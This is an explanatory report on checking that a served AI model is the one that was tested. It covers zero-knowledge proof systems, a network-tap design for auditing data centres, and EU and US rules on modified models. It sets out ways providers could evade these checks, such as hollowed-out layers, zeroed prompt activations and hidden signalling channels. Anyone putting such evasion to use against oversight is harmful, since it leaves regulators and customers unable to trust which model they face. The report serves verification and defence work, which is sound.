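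A provider might get around the limits by lowering the temperature of a four-bit copy, as worked against the cross-entropy test. The looser policy is still an advance for closed models, since a customer can learn how probable a reply is under the committed model without having its weights. A regulator would need to set the limits and test them against quantized copies and related models before relying on them.

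A provider could remove the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. The evaluator would then have to test the integer model too, as with any quantized copy. Anthropic reported no scores on standard benchmarks for its version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much ability the model loses in the conversion.

### What Lean guarantees

Anthropic's team proved three properties of the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. The verifier accepts honest proofs (completeness), a cheating provider has almost no chance of passing (soundness), and the proof doesn't reveal the weights (zero knowledge).

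These guarantees apply to the protocol as the team wrote it in Lean. The release includes a slow verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++, which most people would use. The C++ verifier has no such guarantee, though the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Someone still has to check that the Lean statements mean what they should.

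The prover, the program that makes the proofs, has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false reply past a correct verifier, but it could reveal weights or prevent an honest provider from making a proof. Someone who measures how long the prover takes might also learn something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left to future work. The model's architecture is public by design.

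### Sable: exact replies from open weights

Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, shows that a provider who serves the integer model can give a proof covering every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and the random choices. The customer supplies a number that determines the seed. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and Solberg notes that it would accept a reply the provider had cut short.

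On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove the computation for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. For 16,384 tokens, it took 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. A 4,096-token proof cost about 6.4 cents, so 300 would cost about $19.

Solberg also found that the integer version's top token differed from the sixteen-bit model's at 13.7% of positions, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary eight-bit copy. The conversion lowered the MMLU score from 83.2% to 81.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88.6% to 88.0%.

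Small losses in accuracy can hide larger changes in behaviour. Another model, Qwen3-32B, began 92 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers with step-by-step reasoning, while the integer version did so in 527. Solberg used the model without its usual chat template, which may have made it less stable, but an evaluator could not assume from the accuracy scores that the two versions behave alike.

The integer model is practical to serve. It generated 27.5 tokens per second for one customer at a time, slightly more than an ordinary eight-bit version. With 32 requests at once, it produced 58% as many tokens overall as the eight-bit version, mainly because it processed the prompts slowly. A provider would have to accept this loss on every request, including those nobody audits.

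Sable's main limitation is that it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. For an open model this is harmless and even useful, because anyone can download the published weights, convert them with the same program and confirm the provider's commitment. The proofs are also large, at about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. Solberg recommends them for auditors and considers it impractical to attach one to every reply.

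### FlashProve-Next: sampling the computation

Providers would prefer not to change their serving software. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a system that lets them keep floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and their usual shortcuts. Song is an independent researcher who published the paper in the same month as FlashProve, and it isn't a new version from Anthropic, despite the name. It doesn't appear to have had any outside review.

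While the model writes, the server records values at the boundaries between blocks of computation. Afterwards, the provider commits to these records, and a hash determines which random blocks and tokens to prove. Each block's proof starts from the recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. A result passes if it lies within the error that rounding could cause in that block. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products.

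The weakness is that, by default, the system tolerates just under half of the computation being bad. If at least half is bad, each random check has at most a 1/2 chance of missing it, so the chance that 105 checks all miss it is at most 1/2^105. Song assumes the provider can make up to 2^64 attempts to find a set of checks that misses the bad computation, which raises its chance of success to about 1/2^41. The default uses three sets of 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the tolerated share to a tenth would require 2,073 checks, about 6.6 times as many.

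Song argues that realistic substitutions are much larger than the tolerance. If a provider sends a request to a smaller model, every block is wrong. Quantizing all the matrix products affected 68% of the computation when Song counted each block separately, and all of it when Song included errors carried over from earlier blocks. The system therefore seems a fair defence against ordinary cost-cutting. It doesn't help against an intruder who changes a few important words in a reply, and Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't try to prevent.

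Some of the other exclusions are harder to accept. A provider could set the model's record of the prompt to zero after the first few layers and compute the later layers consistently from there. In Song's example, this avoids about 70% of the work on the prompt and its cache, but only about 4% of the computation counts as bad under the checks. Song calls the trick exotic because its only purpose would be to fool the proof system, but a provider willing to cheat would have that purpose, and the paper explains how to do it. Nobody has measured whether the replies would still be good enough to sell.

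The demonstrations are also small so far. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song also hasn't yet finished showing that this fastest version hides the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Integers | Integers | The provider's own |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No | Intended |
| Part of the reply checked | One token, or all under looser limits | All of it | Random samples |
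| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked exactly | Checked on samples |
| Size of model in main test | 400 billion | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | 111 to 500 MB | About 8 MB |

### The "Hollow LLM" objection

A proof links a reply to committed weights, but it doesn't show that those weights make a capable model. The objection known as "Hollow LLM" is that a provider could commit to a model that has the advertised size but makes little use of it.

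Suppose a provider sells a model with 100 layers. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running set of activations. If the provider sets the output weights of 80 layers to zero, those layers add nothing, and the server can skip them. The provider then commits to the altered weights and proves its replies honestly. Every proof passes because the committed weights produced the reply. With FlashProve, the customer can see that the architecture has 100 layers but not that 80 of them add nothing.

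For an open model, anyone can compare the commitment with the published weights, as in Sable. For a closed one, the best answer is to make the commitment before the evaluation and supply proofs under it with the test replies. If the commitment is to a hollow model, that model is then the one evaluated. It will either score badly or do well enough that its empty layers don't matter much. Customers who later receive proofs under the same commitment know they have the model that earned those scores, though they may still be overpaying for its size.

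A developer could publish a commitment to the hollow model before the test and then use the full model to answer the questions, so the evaluator has to check proofs for a random sample of the test replies or watch the developer compute the commitment from the files under test. Customers must also get the commitment from the evaluator or someone else they trust, as Ticong advises, because a dishonest provider could give them a different one.

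FlashProve's proofs could cover only short tests. The tasks METR uses to measure dangerous abilities can take a skilled person hours, and a model working on one reads and writes far more than 1,024 tokens. For such tasks, the evaluator would have to watch the commitment being made and then test the integer model it covers.

The same objection applies whenever a commitment has to be renewed. Because FlashProve's commitments hide the weights, a customer can't tell by comparing two of them whether they contain the same model. A developer could pass the evaluation with the full model and commit to a hollow one at the first renewal. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or let the evaluator supervise each renewal.

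## Checking a whole data centre: the network-tap proposal

A FlashProve proof covers one reply. It doesn't show that the provider's other replies came from the same model, or that no undeclared model is running on other machines. A provider could prove every reply an auditor picked from its log while leaving a whole building's replies out of it. To answer the fourth question, someone has to account for everything the machines send out.

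Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way to check a whole data centre. Cankaya designed it for an agreement between rival governments, such as the United States and China. Such an agreement might allow companies to run only models on an approved list, even internally.

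The operator owns the data centre, and the verifier wants evidence that the operator follows the rules. In the worst case, each is a government working with all its domestic companies, the operator wants to secretly run something forbidden, and the verifier wants to steal the operator's weights.

Measuring total computation wouldn't show which models the operator runs. Measuring the size of each job wouldn't help much either because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, an operator can break a large job into small ones that look harmless. Cankaya therefore wants a record detailed enough to identify every run of a model.

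### From the cable to the sealed room

The operator first groups its servers into units that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. For serving models, a unit can be as small as a few hundred AI chips. One request then goes through these steps:

1. The request enters the unit through an optical fibre, and the reply leaves the same way. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a small device called a network tap.
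2. The tap hashes the data in batches, without interpreting it. It can't distinguish a reply from a file transfer.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. Another splitter gives the operator the same stream, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
4. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and logs what each stretch of it contains.
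5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, reassemble the request, run the declared model on it again, and confirm that the model is on the list.
7. If the computers agree, they release a result. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the list of hashes they checked.

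Suppose the operator secretly uses an unlisted model for 1% of its replies. Those replies pass through the tap, so the verifier has their hashes. When the verifier picks one to check, the operator can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match. If the operator supplies the real data but claims that a listed model wrote the reply, rerunning that model will produce a different reply. The operator also fails the check if it supplies nothing. By the earlier sampling rule, about 300 random checks will usually catch at least one reply from the unlisted model.

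The tap also gives the verifier its own record of what left the machines, which fixes a weakness of the escrow arrangement, in which the developer wrote the log.

But the same cable carries file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic, and an unlisted model's answers could be hidden among them. Cankaya wants nearly all outgoing data to be reproducible from the incoming data and the declared computations, but lists whether this is feasible as an open question. Placing the taps closer to the chips would reveal more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this very difficult, and warns that taps further out may capture too little to be of much use.

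An optional memory check could help find hidden models. The verifier fills a server's free memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a deadline. If an undeclared model occupied part of the memory, some of the data would have to be stored elsewhere. Fetching it from another server takes about one to two microseconds, while reading local memory takes at most about 0.2. Filling the working memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

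### Which parts both sides must trust

TEEs require trust in the chipmaker, which rival governments are unlikely to share. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

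In Cankaya's design, the only parts both sides need to trust are the splitters, one-way optical links and physical enclosures, which contain no digital logic. Each side uses its own computers for everything else. The sealed room contains at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every cluster gets the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

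Rerunning a large model takes powerful GPUs, which may themselves be untrustworthy. A small trusted device therefore gives the GPUs the inputs but withholds the reply the operator claims to have sent, so they can't fake a match. The device then compares their output with that reply.

The operator also has to make sure that the verifier's equipment doesn't hide messages in the brightness or timing of its light signals. The operator's equipment converts the outgoing light into electrical signals and back, which removes any such messages. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which can check that the operator forwarded the data unchanged.

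The verifier outside the building receives the hashes, the results of the checks and perhaps broad labels such as "prompt completion". It doesn't receive prompts, replies, code or weights, even in encrypted form. A small leak is still possible, because a device in the room could be made to give a different result from the others to signal one bit of information. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

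### Guards and inspections

The verifier's hashes are useful only if the operator can't send data around the taps. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap cables, and everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Sensors would also monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, and would send the verifier only an alarm.

Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals, and check who made each device. They might need to replace a splitter and take the original to a laboratory. The operator could require inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

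Radio waves and power lines are the most serious hidden channels. Cankaya proposes using jamming and filters to keep their data rates below kilobits per second, because blocking them completely would be much harder. At 17 bits per token, one kilobit per second can still carry about 60 tokens per second, which is enough for one secret user but too little for a secret commercial service.

### Cost and readiness

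Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, not estimates. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that are already for sale. Nobody has built the whole system, though some of its parts exist:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record exchange traffic in Frankfurt |
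| Hashing at network speed | Mostly solved in research; Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | Built on a programmable switch, but not yet in fixed circuits |
| Taps that work without shared trust | Schematic design |
| Exact reruns | Shown for Qwen3 4B with slow, unoptimised software |
| Memory checks | Early experiments by the company Amodo Design |
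| Sealed room | Simpler systems exist for inspecting nuclear warheads |

The schematic design comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Cankaya says the design still needs both engineering tests and attempts to break it. Other open problems include powering the taps securely and enabling a device to raise an alarm that the operator can't suppress.

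Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. In Cankaya's example, a company has 200,000 GPUs and answers 17 billion requests a day. With zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

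That would still allow nearly 4.8 million forbidden requests a day. This may be tolerable if the worry is that a cheaper model is being substituted, but not if a few thousand requests could help someone plan a cyberattack. Cankaya wants any cheating that escapes detection to be too small to matter, and asks readers how small that is. At the speeds Anthropic reported, FlashProve could prove the same number of short requests on two GPUs, but the mismatch with customers' replies would remain.

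### Undeclared machines

The taps cover every reply that leaves the monitored machines, but a provider could serve some customers from a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya posted a version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* online for comment, and one reader objected that the scheme needs both sides to track chips first. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but called it out of scope, and expected the solution to be more political than technical.

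*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes relying partly on satellite images and intelligence work to find undeclared sites. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power. But the report assumes, as a worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, which would be harder to find.

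For a simpler check, a domestic auditor could pose as a customer, as in the escrow arrangement, and then ask the provider to show which tap recorded each reply. If the provider couldn't match a reply to a tap's hash, the reply probably came from an unmonitored machine.

### Encryption and confidentiality

A tap can hash encrypted traffic because it doesn't need to read it. The sealed room needs the readable text, so the operator would have to supply the keys. The operator would also have to record any random numbers used in the encryption, since these could otherwise carry hidden data. Services like Apple's Private Cloud Compute pose a bigger problem, because the operator couldn't hand over users' prompts for a check without changing the service's design.

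The sealed room is also a security risk, because it exposes the operator's weights and its customers' data to the verifier's programmable computers. Cankaya says that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter. The room might need only three server racks, so it is more practical to guard closely than a whole data centre, but every monitored site would need one. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. This would leave fewer places to protect, but the operator's secrets would have to leave its own building.

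### Exact reruns and false alarms

Another reader argued that exact reruns would force companies to rebuild and freeze all their software, which would slow honest work and push it onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The operator needs to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The checker can then repeat the additions in the same order. Unlike Verde's RepOps, this method doesn't require slowing down every reply.

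The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training, where exact repetition is harder. Only inference matters for checking served replies. Still, Cankaya's demonstration used a model with 4 billion weights, and a service with several kinds of chip and frequent software updates would be a much harder test.

Readers also worried about false alarms. If the system often flagged innocent activity, a cheater could pass off real violations as more false alarms. This is a serious objection to another of Cankaya's goals, having AI agents in the sealed room judge whether customers are using a model for forbidden purposes. Checking a model against a list is much less ambiguous, because its hash is either on the list or not. But a failed rerun could still come from a hardware fault, and Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating such failures to later negotiation.

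### Prospects for use

Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could within a few years of serious effort. They describe two ways to do it, one using the TEEs in existing chips and the other using network hardware like Cankaya's taps. Governments could run both at once, so that a flaw in one wouldn't defeat the other. They estimate that hardware outside the AI chips might take as little as several months to design and install, but acknowledge that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network hardware at scale.

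Political agreement looks further away than the technology. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

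The workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proving which version of a model is running as apparently "both technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful", so this doesn't have to wait for a treaty. The summary is more cautious about checks between states, where attestations from chips in an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use, which are harder to fake and reveal fewer secrets. Power readings might help distinguish training from serving, but they could hardly distinguish a tested checkpoint from a slightly retrained one.

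A regulator overseeing a company in its own country could also use a lighter version of the taps, because it could legally enter the building and might be willing to trust ordinary chips. It would need only taps that it controlled, a record of their hashes, and an escrow agent to rerun a few hundred replies a month.

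## The EU AI Act when a tested model changes

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), already gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal powers over the developers of large models. The Act has no general rule that a served model must match the tested one, but it does require companies to reassess or report certain changes. These duties differ between high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

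An AI system is a finished product, such as a tool that ranks job applications. It is high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, which includes hiring and credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can run inside many products. If a recruitment tool uses another company's language model, the first set of rules applies to the tool's vendor and the second to the model's developer. (The Act calls both of them "providers", even if a third company runs the servers.)

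### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the vendor does this assessment itself.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system's release that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the vendor assessed it.

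The Act's introductory recitals guide its interpretation but aren't binding. Recital 128 calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition in Article 3 requires that the change actually affect compliance. A vendor that switches to an eight-bit copy of its model would probably have to reassess the system under the recital's wording. The article's wording would let it skip the reassessment if its tests showed that the copy was accurate enough.

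A vendor can avoid the question by planning the change. If it tests the sixteen-bit and eight-bit versions in the first assessment and documents both, a later switch shouldn't count as substantial. There is some doubt even here, because Article 43 mentions planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after release, while the definition in Article 3 covers planned changes to any system. (Medical-device regulators also approve some changes in advance.)

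The vendor must keep technical documentation for ten years, including the software versions, the planned changes, signed and dated test reports, and a description of later changes. The system must automatically log events, including those that could help reveal a substantial modification, and the vendor must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A log could record the hash of the weights used for each reply, but the Act doesn't require this.

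A vendor can only reassess changes it knows about, but the developer of a language model may update the model without telling the vendor. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus", made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement could require notice of every new checkpoint, or a signed manifest, but the companies decide the details.

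### Dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus also postponed most of these rules. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but there is little to check in a conformity assessment until the requirements apply.

A system already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recital of the original Act equates a "significant change" with a substantial modification, so the same doubts apply. This exemption gives vendors a reason to describe their updates as minor. An authority that suspected an undisclosed update would have to check whether the system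 still ran the model it had in November 2027, and a manifest from that time would make this much easier.

The Omnibus explains the exemption in terms of physical products. Once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. This works less well for a hosted service than for machines, because the service has no separate units and the vendor can replace the AI model for every customer at once.

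### What developers report under the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

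The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, a developer releasing a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report describes the versions on the market or soon to be released, explains how their risks differ, and includes the system prompt. The developer must also justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable.

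After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do, which may result from further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report at once.

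Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

These rules should catch a major upgrade, but the developer decides whether a change is material. If it wrongly judges a change harmless, it may not report the change for months, or at all.

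### Which version the developer must test

The Code doesn't require the tested and served weights to be identical. Its appendix on evaluations mostly addresses tests that make a model look weaker than it is. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the test conditions must match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. If customers can give the model web access and let it work for hours, a test with short questions and no tools would not be enough.

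The Code is more specific about access after release. The developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. An early checkpoint, like the version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested, would not meet this commitment if the developer was selling a stronger version. But an evaluator who connects through the developer's ordinary service would still need the methods described earlier to confirm which version is running.

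A developer can reuse an earlier evaluation in two ways. First, it doesn't have to repeat parts of an assessment that are "still appropriate", and the Code doesn't set a time limit or a maximum difference between versions. Second, it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which exempts the new model from outside evaluation and from the six-monthly updates. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

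This comparison of accuracy scores can miss changes in behaviour, like the one Solberg found in the integer version of Qwen3-32B. The Code also requires developers to consider known differences, but a developer that runs only the benchmarks may not discover a change like this.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that such changes never create a new model. A developer could therefore replace the weights many times and still legally have the same model, even though each version would have a different hash. The developer would have to keep the documentation current.

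Another company that modifies the model may become the provider of a new one. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which would be 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own changes.

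The threshold keeps small companies from having to document a huge model just because they adapted it slightly. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals of harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the computation used in training and yet could greatly increase the risk. The Commission could still call this a significant change, because the threshold is only indicative. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

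### Three changes to one model

Suppose it is 2028, and a developer that follows the Code has tested a language model at 16-bit precision and sent its Model Report to the AI Office. A vendor uses the model in a new recruitment tool, which has passed its conformity assessment.

First, the developer switches to an eight-bit copy to save money. It has to update any documentation that this makes inaccurate. It needs a new risk assessment only if quantization materially undermines the old one, which seems unlikely if the copy is no more capable. But the developer might use the savings to let the model reason for longer, and the Code lists extra computing time as an example of a possible material change. It's also unclear whether the Model Report must list the copy, because the Code doesn't specify how different a copy must be to count as a separate "version".

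The vendor mainly needs to know whether the tool still meets the accuracy level stated in its instructions. Cai and colleagues found that eight-bit copies often lose little accuracy on average. But a recruitment tool could become less accurate for one group of applicants even if its average accuracy barely changed, so the vendor should test the copy on job applications before concluding that compliance is unaffected.

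Next, the developer changes the system prompt. The Model Report is now out of date because it contains the old prompt, but the developer has to update it only if the risks have materially changed. Making the tone friendlier would probably not require an update. An instruction to answer questions about dangerous chemicals more fully could require a new assessment before the change takes effect. The developer has to judge the cases in between, and might never have to update the report for a prompt that barely affects behaviour.

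If the vendor has its own system prompt and changes it so that the tool infers applicants' personalities instead of checking their qualifications, it has probably changed the tool's purpose. That would be a substantial modification, but comparing hashes of the weights wouldn't reveal it because the weights are the same.

The last case is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset. A model fine-tuned by its developer is legally the same model, but further training is another of the Code's examples. When it materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies, the developer must complete the new assessment and report before release. A vendor that fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions will almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold, so it won't become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

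The vendor may still need a new conformity assessment for its tool, because training on past decisions could introduce bias or reduce accuracy. A change too small to create a new model can therefore still require reassessing the product that contains it. If a customer made the substantial modification instead, the customer would take over the vendor's legal duties for the modified tool. The Omnibus requires the original vendor to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and providing access for testing.

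### Documents, access and the missing proof

None of these rules requires a company to prove technically that the model it serves is the one it tested. The closest provision is a field for evidence of the model's authenticity in the documentation form in the Code's transparency chapter. For example, the evidence could be a hash if the developer distributes the files, or the web address if it offers the model as a service. Developers need to provide this evidence only "where available", and an address shows where customers send their requests but not which weights process them.

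The AI Office therefore relies first on documents. Article 91 of the Act allows it to demand a developer's documentation and other information. If that isn't enough to assess compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can request access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Its access can include everything available to the developer's own employees. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

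With this access, the Commission could use most of the methods from earlier sections. Its experts could hash the files on a production server and compare the hashes with a manifest from the original tests. They could check the serving code for a rounding step, or rerun a sample of replies with Token-DiFR. If the servers had TEEs, the experts could request attestations. The regulation mentions none of these methods, so the Commission would have to specify the access it needed in each request.

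The Commission can also order the developer to turn off logging that would record the tests, which should help keep the test questions secret. But the developer would still know an evaluation was under way, so the Commission should send some requests through ordinary accounts and compare the replies with those from the server it inspected.

An evaluation also covers only a limited period. The regulation provides for near-real-time information through an API, and the Commission decides how and for how long a developer shares it. The Commission might use this to receive log hashes or attestations continuously, though it's unclear whether it could demand them solely to check for model substitution. A developer could also commit to providing this evidence, and the Commission can make that commitment binding.

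The AI Office has separate powers over AI systems when the same company or group of related companies makes both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions. Under the Omnibus, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also order the company to provide access to its systems. The right to enter doesn't extend to data centres outside the EU, which may process many customers' requests. For those, the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspection and the company's cooperation.

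Customers get much less information than authorities, who receive the documentation and full Model Reports, although a developer that follows the Code may have to publish summaries. The rules about tested versions wouldn't have stopped Meta from sending LMArena a special version of Maverick, because they concern risk assessments and reports to the AI Office, not rankings on a private website.

### Enforcement since August 2026

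The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The regulation on evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is too recent for courts to have settled what counts as a material change.

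Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the rules on models, refusing access to a model, and giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A developer that swapped its model and answered such a request by saying it was still serving the tested one would risk a fine for the false answer, even if the swap itself had broken no rule.

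Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, it can take temporary measures first, including keeping a model off the market.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and some steps in an investigation restart this period. The same basic limit applies to the AI Office's powers over AI systems, but vendors of high-risk systems may delete their logs after six months. An authority could therefore still be able to fine a vendor after the records of which model produced a reply are gone. A regulator that wants to investigate old replies should ask for manifests when companies run their tests and, as soon as it suspects a substitution, use its power under the Omnibus to order vendors to keep logs.

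## American law and service contracts

In the United States, rules for the largest AI models come mainly from California, New York and Illinois. The European Commission can inspect a developer's servers, but none of these states expressly gives an outsider that right. An American customer who suspects that a model has been substituted may therefore have to rely on consumer-protection law or its own contract.

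### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.)

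The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial in its safety framework, a document it publishes and has to follow. If only large gains in ability count under the framework, the developer can switch to an eight-bit copy of the model or rewrite the system prompt without publishing a new report. The report doesn't have to include a version number or a hash, so readers may not notice that the model has changed.

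The assessed model can also differ from the released one. Under SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer wouldn't have to publish a report on an early checkpoint like the one METR tested. The developer would have to summarise the risk assessments for the model it released, but the law doesn't require those assessments to use the released weights.

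Two other provisions could still apply to a substitution. One bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer could break this rule by claiming that the model now in service had passed a test that only an earlier version had taken. But a statement that was true at release doesn't obviously become a violation when the developer later changes the weights.

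The other provision penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the developer promised there to serve only assessed checkpoints, or to repeat certain tests after any further training, California's attorney general could enforce that promise. The developer could drop the promise, but would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A developer must report unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights only if they result in death or injury, or if the incident is reportable on other grounds. An intruder could therefore alter a model's answers without the developer having to report it.

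### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use almost the same wording as California for changed models. Both require a new report for a substantially modified version and leave it to large developers to explain what they count as a substantial modification. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare many reports by computer, but the reports wouldn't identify the weights.

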